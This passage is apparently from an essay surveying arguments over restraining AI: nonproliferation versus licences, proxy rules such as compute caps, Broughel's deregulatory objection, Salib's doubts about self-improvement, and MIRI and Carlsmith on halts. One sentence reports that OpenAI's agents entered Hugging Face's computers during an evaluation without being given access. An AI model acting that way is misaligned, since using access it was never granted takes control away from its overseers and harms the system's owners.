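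The argument about fragile markets applies to licences more than to a halt, because if nobody may build a superintelligence, no small group of licensed companies controls one. The argument about enforcement applies to both. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation would be appealing, and possibly necessary, if superintelligence were coming, and that some of their own measures, such as encouraging open models, might then make it harder to control. So the dispute is mostly over whether superintelligence is coming. In a Substack reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that they are probably closer to right about jobs in 2035 but thinks AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. That challenges their premise but doesn't address their doubts about enforcement.

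They assumed that organisations would give an AI system consequential access only after it had behaved well in less important work. That assumption looks weaker after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's computers during an evaluation without anyone giving them access.

### Rules that miss their purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, written by lawyers for LawAI, examines rules that rely on a proxy, an easily checked stand-in for what lawmakers care about. A 55 mph speed limit, for example, is a proxy for safe driving. It catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but anyone can check whether a driver is obeying it.

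Proxies fail most often with new technology. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, which the treaty allowed. The two countries agreed on better wording in 1979. In 1992, Congress wrote detailed rules for digital music recorders but exempted music stored on computer hard drives. When MP3 players arrived, a court found that the rules didn't cover them.

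A compute cap is like a speed limit. An inspector can check it by counting FLOP, but a developer may reach the same abilities through distillation or a better algorithm. "No unbounded AIs" is like an instruction to drive safely. It states the goal directly, so it is harder to evade by changing the technology, but an inspector has to judge every case and a developer cannot be sure beforehand whether a system will be allowed.

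LawAI recommends relying less on proxies, reviewing rules often, and stating a law's purpose clearly in its text. The last recommendation supports being open about a ban. If a statute says it exists to prevent AGI until people can control it, a judge can use that purpose to decide whether the statute covers an unforeseen training method. A vaguer purpose, such as making AI safe, would let the maker of a popular assistant argue that its product serves the purpose.

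### Restriction before evidence

Deregulators object to making rules before anyone understands the problem. In *Rules for Robots*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the economist James Broughel criticised the 2023 proposals for licences and new agencies as lacking detail and evidence. He described this approach as "Ready! Fire! Aim!", a phrase he borrowed from William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency. Broughel argues that companies often have strong reasons to fix their own products, and that the risks differ so much between uses that regulators should judge them case by case.

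That approach suits a tumour scanner, which medical regulators already cover. It suits a general agent less well, because the same agent may do medical, financial and military work. Broughel would give extreme risks priority once someone has shown that they are large enough, and accepts that they may need more aggressive solutions. Tegmark wants the developer to show that the danger is small, so while evidence is thin, each man's rule favours the side he trusts.

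The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, rejects the assumption in many accounts of catastrophe that an AI able to improve itself would do so because greater ability helps with almost any goal. He warns against rules aimed at the wrong danger because he thinks a preoccupation with minor dangers could hold back useful work, including discoveries that would make AI safer, and draw attention away from bigger dangers.

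If he is right, the case for ControlAI's condition against AIs improving AIs is weaker. It still has some force because companies already tell their agents to help develop the next models, and that work can outpace human supervisors whether or not the agents want to do it.

### Critics who want more than a standard

MIRI's researchers and others who expect superintelligence to kill everyone think any rule that a company can satisfy is too weak, because regulators make mistakes. If a regulator wrongly approves 1% of dangerous systems and companies submit 100 of them, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A halt avoids that error, although hidden projects can still defeat it.

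Carlsmith takes their fear seriously. He thinks people who admit that superintelligence could kill everyone, but oppose any serious restraint, are in effect planning to die in the scenarios where only restraint would work. But he also lists costs that advocates should acknowledge:

- International restraint tends to concentrate power over AI in a few hands.
- Unwise restraint could give ground to authoritarian states.
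- Badly designed rules could cause a backlash without making anyone safer.
- Capability could build up unused and then reach an unprepared society all at once.

He criticises the most extreme halts for prohibiting nearly everything, when the time they gain is useful mainly if alignment research continues. MIRI's draft leaves some room for this research by allowing monitored training below the cap. Carlsmith wants governments to "build the brakes" now so that they can stop if the evidence gets worse. He expects domestic regulation to be easier than an agreement between countries, and accepts that the harms of a particular form of restraint could outweigh its benefits even if some risk of losing control remains.
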